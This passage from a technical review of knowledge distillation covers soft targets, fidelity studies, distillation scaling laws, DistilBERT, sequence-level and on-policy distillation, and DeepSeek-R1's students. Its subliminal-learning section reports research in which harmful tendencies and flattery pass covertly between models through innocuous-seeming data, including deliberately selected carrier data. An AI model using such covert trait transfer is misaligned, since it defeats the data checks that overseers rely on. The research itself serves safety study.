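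These studies mostly gave the teacher and the student the same data, and the gains they compared were only a few percentage points. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) instead trained each teacher on a full data set and pairs of students on varying fractions of it. The students in each pair had the same architecture and settings, but one learned from hard labels and the other from the teacher's outputs. A third kind of student learned from smoothed labels. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, with gains in percentage points over hard labels.

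| Share of data | Accuracy with hard labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Label smoothing added about half a point regardless of the amount of data, while distillation added up to 25 points. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that distillation is just label smoothing. They are right for small data sets, but part of distillation's gain there must come from the teacher's larger training set, as in the 2015 speech experiment. When the student trains on all the data, the teacher no longer has this advantage, and label smoothing adds about a fifth as much as distillation. Regularization may well explain that fifth of distillation's gain.

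A further test separates the effect of soft targets from that of the teacher's extra data. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's top class for each image. These hard labels came from the same teacher, but the gains were consistently smaller than with soft targets, especially with little data. The probabilities of the other classes therefore matter, and so does their pattern, since uniform smoothing can't replace them. This is the best evidence so far for dark knowledge, at least in image classification.

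They also compared the networks' internal features. On images, distilled students developed features more like the teacher's than label-trained students did, although they saw only its outputs. In language models, distilled students' features were often less like the teacher's than those of label-trained students. Distillation may therefore work differently for images and language.

### Variance and pooled features

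The variance explanation also predicts larger gains with less data. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) supports the explanation more directly by showing that students' training was less noisy and their final accuracy higher when their teachers' outputs were closer to the true class probabilities. But the explanation probably can't account for the largest gains on CIFAR-100. Allen-Zhu and Li note that this data set has essentially no label noise. The true probabilities must therefore be close to the hard labels, which leaves little variance for soft targets to remove.

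Allen-Zhu and Li tested their explanation with ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100. The last column of the table is for self-distillation, in which the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student.

| Network | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Student of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
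| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 83.6% |

It is surprising at first that self-distillation helps, since the teacher is no better than the student would be if trained without a teacher. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the student learns some features because of its own starting weights and others from the teacher, so it becomes a small ensemble in one network. They predict from their proof that this roughly halves the errors.

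They then averaged ten students that had each learned from the ensemble. For ResNet-28-2, this raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.4%, whereas averaging ten ordinary networks had raised it by almost five points. The students had therefore learned many of the same features, as predicted. But the results match the proof only partly, because the student in the proof does as well as the ensemble, while these students achieved between 40% and 72% of the ensemble's gain. The explanation is also compatible with dark knowledge, because under this explanation the small probabilities could contain traces of features that the student would otherwise not learn.

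### Students that disagree with their teachers

If a student improves by learning what its teacher knows, the two should make similar predictions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured this similarity, which they called fidelity, separately from accuracy. One measure was how often both networks chose the same class for a new image. In several experiments the two had the same architecture, so the student could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly.

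Agreement between student and teacher rose above 99% for a small network on MNIST once the transfer set was large enough, but it stayed below 80% for a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, even after Stanton and colleagues had added 50,000 synthetic images. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it was not a perfect copy. As the transfer set grew, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

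Fidelity is more useful when the teacher is much better than the student would be alone. With an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, the student's accuracy rose slightly as its agreement with the teacher rose. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways to alter the training images, but the best agreement they reached with an ensemble of five was about 86%. Students that had learned from a completely different teacher often agreed with this ensemble almost as well, so much of the agreement arose because both models were right.

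Students often failed to match the teacher even on the transfer set, so too little data was not the main cause. In a simpler test with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor match when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when it was 37.5%. A perfect solution therefore existed, but ordinary training from random weights did not reach it.

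Lanzillotta and colleagues revised this view for small data sets. In self-distillation with varying amounts of data, the students that improved most over training on labels were also those whose agreement with the teacher rose most. Agreement never reached 100%, so a student can benefit without matching its teacher exactly. The correlation doesn't prove that copying caused the gains, because a more accurate student will agree more often with any accurate teacher. The link appears weaker in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought students closer to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this closeness had no statistically significant correlation with the students' performance.

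### Better teachers, worse students

Ba and Caruana had found that more accurate teachers made better students. Cho and Hariharan found exceptions in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019). They trained ResNet18 as the student on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using progressively larger teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error, distillation stopped early |
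|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Cho and Hariharan found that the student got slightly worse as its teacher improved, and that it did worse with every teacher than when trained on labels alone. Better teachers may give less informative targets because they are more confident, but raising the temperature to soften those targets did not help. Cho and Hariharan concluded that the student was too small to imitate the larger teachers. On CIFAR-10, students did disagree more often with larger teachers than with smaller ones, even on the training images.

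Distillation improved accuracy early in training and reduced it later, apparently because the small student could not fit both the teacher and the labels. Cho and Hariharan therefore switched off the distillation loss partway through and finished training on the labels alone. The students of all three teachers then beat the student trained without one, although the smallest teacher still produced the best student. Stopping the teacher's training early also helped, but distilling in steps, from a large network to a medium one and then to a small one, did not.

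Later work measured the effect in language models, which are classifiers too: they give a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters at Apple. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's cross-entropy on new text, usually to within 1%:

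L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's number of parameters, D the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃_S the loss it would reach by ordinary training on the same tokens. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. The second term, which is everything after the first L_T, measures how far the student falls short of copying its teacher. Its last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factors before that bracket grow as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At first, improving the teacher lowers the student's loss, but eventually the second term grows faster than L_T falls, and the student gets worse.

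The formula doesn't include the teacher's size, so a large teacher trained briefly and a small one trained for longer should produce equally good students if their losses are equal. The result depends on how well the teacher predicts text compared with how well the student could do alone. The mismatch that Cho and Hariharan described therefore involves more than size.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. When the student learned mainly from the teacher, the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement on text like the training data, whatever the teacher's size. On other kinds of text and on question-answering benchmarks, the teacher's size also mattered. With teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, benchmark accuracy improved by 4.3% when the teacher was the same size as the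 student, and by 2.8% when it had 8 billion parameters.

Weaker teachers could help too, as long as the student still learned mostly from the real text. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, improved the student's benchmark accuracy by a relative 1.3%, or about half a percentage point, but made it slightly worse at predicting text. Lu and Liu reported the best of six weightings of the two losses for each teacher, which tends to exaggerate small gains, so the larger differences are more convincing.

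### When distillation saves computation

Lu and Liu compared students trained on the same number of tokens, which leaves out the teacher's computation. Busbridge and colleagues included it. If a teacher already exists, or will have other uses, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training is at least as good, because the student can learn as much as its size allows directly from the data, while an imperfect teacher limits what it learns. If the computation budget must also cover training a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is always better.

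Lanzillotta and colleagues found a similar difference between saving data and saving computation. Their distilled students matched students trained on labels while using about a third of the data. But when they distilled a small language model from each of three teachers of increasing size and counted the computation needed to run the teacher, distillation was less efficient than training on the text alone for two of the three.

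## Later uses: DistilBERT and language models taught by other models

Language models suit the 2015 method well because predicting each token is a classification problem, with as many classes as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it. A student can learn from a teacher language model by matching its probabilities, by training on text the teacher generates, or by generating text for the teacher to score.

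### Matching the teacher's probabilities

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling gaps in text. For the last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful …", it gives high probabilities to *day* and *life* and lower ones to many other reasonable words, such as *future* and *story*. Sanh, Debut and colleagues at the company Hugging Face used probabilities like these to train a smaller model, which they described in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019).

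The student, DistilBERT, has the same design as BERT but six layers instead of twelve. Sanh and colleagues removed layers rather than making them narrower because the number of layers has more effect on speed. Keeping the width also let them copy every second layer of BERT into the student as its starting weights. They then trained the student on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, the same text that BERT had learned from. The loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

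- the soft-target loss from the 2015 method
- the hard-target loss, with the missing word as the label
- a cosine loss, which is lowest when the student's internal activations point in the same direction as the teacher's

| | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 66 million |
| Time to process one test set on a CPU | 668 s | 410 s |
| GLUE (average of nine language tasks) | 79.5 | 77.0 |
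| IMDb (judging film reviews) | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage, F1 score) | 88.5 | 85.8 |

Sanh and colleagues reported that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and ran 60% faster. The losses varied across the GLUE tasks. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 69.3 to 59.9. On WNLI, DistilBERT scored 56.3 and BERT 53.5, but a model can score 56.3 by always giving the more common answer. Without WNLI, DistilBERT keeps about 96% of BERT's average score.

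Training DistilBERT took about 90 hours on eight GPUs. Sanh and colleagues compare this with RoBERTa, a BERT model with an improved training recipe, which needed a day on 1,024 larger GPUs. The comparison favours DistilBERT because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which supplied DistilBERT's targets and starting weights.

They also removed the parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on the GLUE average.

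| Change | Effect on GLUE average |
|---|---|
| No soft-target loss | −2.96 |
| No cosine loss | −1.46 |
| No hard-target loss | −0.31 |
| Random starting weights instead of copied layers | −3.69 |

The soft targets were the most useful of the three losses, and the hard targets hardly mattered. But copying the layers helped more than any single loss, so DistilBERT didn't learn only from its teacher's outputs. The experiment doesn't include a student trained without BERT, so it doesn't show the total benefit of having a teacher. The cosine loss has a precedent in *FitNets* (2014), in which Romero, Ballas and colleagues trained a student's middle layer to predict its teacher's. The student was deeper and narrower than its teacher, and beat it on CIFAR-10 by 91.6% to 90.2%.

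### Matching the teacher's text

A student can also train on text generated by the teacher, but this text contains much less information than the probabilities. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6 to *day*, 0.3 to *life* and 0.1 to *story* as the next token. The generated text contains only one of these words, so the student gets a hard target drawn at random. The student rarely sees several draws after the same long passage, so it has to average over similar passages. But this method does not require access to the teacher's logits, and the student's vocabulary can differ from the teacher's.

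This approach comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, first had a student match the teacher's probabilities for each word, which they called word-level distillation. But a translator has to produce whole sentences, so they also wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over sentences. For a source sentence s, that loss is

L = −Σₜ q(t|s) log p(t|s)

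where t runs over every possible translation, q is the teacher's probability for it and p the student's. Nobody can compute this sum, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sentences of ten words. Kim and Rush therefore replaced the whole distribution with the teacher's most probable translation. They searched for it with beam search, which builds a sentence word by word and keeps the few best partial sentences at each step. The student then trained on these translations as if they were ordinary data.

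Their English–German teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, human translations only | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 |
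| Student, sequence-level distillation | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The result is surprising because the teacher assigned its top translation an average probability of only 1.3%, so the student wasn't trained on the other 98.7% of the distribution. Kim and Rush suggest that this helped, since a small student doesn't have to use its capacity to model every acceptable translation. The probability of the student's top translation rose from 0.9% to 16.9%, which made that translation easy to find without beam search. With greedy decoding, the student was ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search and nearly as good.

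The student also became worse at predicting what human translators had written. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 8.2 to 22.7. In a smaller Thai–English experiment, word-level distillation did slightly better with beam search, scoring 13.6 to 13.4. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, still treats the two methods as the main ways of learning from a teacher's outputs.

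In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same principle to reasoning. Its model DeepSeek-R1 had learned to solve problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company then fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. Four were Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned these students only on the samples, without reinforcement learning.

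DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason just as well without a teacher, by running more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
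| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, and by more than 25 points on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. But the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. DeepSeek acknowledged that going beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also emphasised that the smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics. That student did much worse than GPT-4o on the science and programming tests, so its gains were narrower than the mathematics scores suggest.

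### Scoring the student's own text

A student trained on its teacher's text is trained only to continue what the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, where one mistake can lead to a situation its training never covered. Kim and Rush had already noted that wrong predictions can cause later ones. Long reasoning makes this problem worse. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing an unrecoverable error, only about 37% of 1,000-token answers would avoid one.

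On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own attempts. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues developed a version for language models in a 2024 conference paper. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its probabilities for each next token given what the student has written so far. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes the loss for an answer of N tokens as

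L = (1/N) Σᵢ D(pᵢ, qᵢ)

averaged over questions and answers, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's distributions at position i and D measures the mismatch between them. The student therefore receives a correction at every token, including those that follow its mistakes. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, it may receive only one reward for the whole answer.

Many versions use the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), for D, whereas the 2015 loss corresponds to the forward version, Σ p log(p/q). The choice matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One student concentrates on the first token, with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and another spreads its probability almost evenly, with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The forward divergence is lower for the second student (0.35 against 1.57),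 because the first almost never produces a token that the teacher often would. The first student has the lower reverse divergence (0.62 against 0.89), because the second often produces a token that the teacher almost never would. When a student has to write a coherent answer, producing such unlikely tokens is usually the worse fault.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, using an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on text from larger models. The model initially solved 55.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. As in DeepSeek's comparison, these figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

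On-policy distillation also needs more access to the teacher than training on text does. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) assumes that the teacher and student share a vocabulary and that the teacher's probabilities are available, which rules out most closed models. It proposes giving more weight to a teacher's token when the student is likely to earn a higher reward after it, because a token that starts a clever proof is of little use to a student that can't finish it.

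When no stronger teacher is available or affordable, a model can serve as its own teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which a copy of the student scores the student's attempts using information the student doesn't have. Researchers are also extending on-policy distillation to earlier stages of training. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages from its training corpus, and the teacher gives feedback on only 16 candidate tokens at each position instead of the full vocabulary.

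### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also transmit traits unintentionally. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

The simplest version uses MNIST digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, and its training ignores the extra outputs. The student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher. It learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. On average, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly, against 10% for guessing.

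The explanation is that all the outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the extra outputs change with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step on the squared error then changes the student's weights by εJᵀJΔ, where ε is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

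Δ · εJᵀJΔ = ε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher had also taken only one step, it would have moved in the direction that most reduced its errors on digits, so the student's step would tend to reduce them too. This argument fails when the two networks have different starting weights, because the difference between them then has little to do with what the teacher learned. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with a similar network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Students reached 75.2% accuracy when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when they did not.

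The argument covers only one small training step, but Kitkana and Arora found the same effect over full training runs. On 78% of steps, the correction for the extra outputs pointed slightly towards better digit classification. When they removed that component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

In the language-model version, the researchers instruct a teacher to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a copy of the original model on the rest. Li and colleagues did this with cats and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, and the student did so in 91.1%. For a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, the figure was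 2.9%. Cloud and colleagues got similar effects with code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and with harmful tendencies as well as harmless preferences. The effect mostly did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Later work confirms the effect but finds it inconsistent. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced it in Qwen and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma, but found almost none in Ministral. Even in Qwen, training on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made the student less likely to name that animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight further tasks, although in one of them a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly while a preference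 for giraffes did not transfer at all.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappears when all the weights are trainable. The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. In one case, a student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 13.0% without one, close to the original 8.9%. The paper's title is too broad for neural networks in general, since the MNIST version of the experiment doesn't use LoRA.

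Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for this transfer in language models. Instructing the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and the student learns a similar vector as it learns to reproduce them. Removing that vector from the student eliminated more than half of the transferred behaviour. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the transfer fails between them.

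The trait can persist through more than one round of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains of models, each trained on numbers generated by the previous one. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers about animals, and the tenth still did in 21.1%. The researchers chose two of the three chains because many of the teacher's outputs passed the filter, so other chains may lose the trait sooner.

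Checking the content of training data is therefore not enough when teacher and student share a base model. DeepSeek's students had different base models from their teacher, which should have made this kind of transfer less likely. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that flattery and harmful tendencies passed between different models when researchers selected ordinary-looking preference data to carry them.

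### Closed models and other uses of the word

Training on the output of another company's model has become a subject of political dispute. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, in violation of the terms of use. The Associated Press article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations. China's foreign ministry rejected the claims as unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technology. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry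 called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Training on a closed model's text uses no soft targets, so it is closer to Kim and Rush's sequence-level method than to the method in the 2015 paper.

The term "distillation" is also used in AI alignment, in Paul Christiano's proposal for iterated distillation and amplification. A fast model is trained to imitate a slower, "amplified" system, such as a person working with many copies of the current model, and the process is then repeated with the new model. The 2015 method also trains a fast model to imitate a slower one, but Christiano's proposal aims to build increasingly capable models that stay aligned with human intentions, and the training need not use soft targets.
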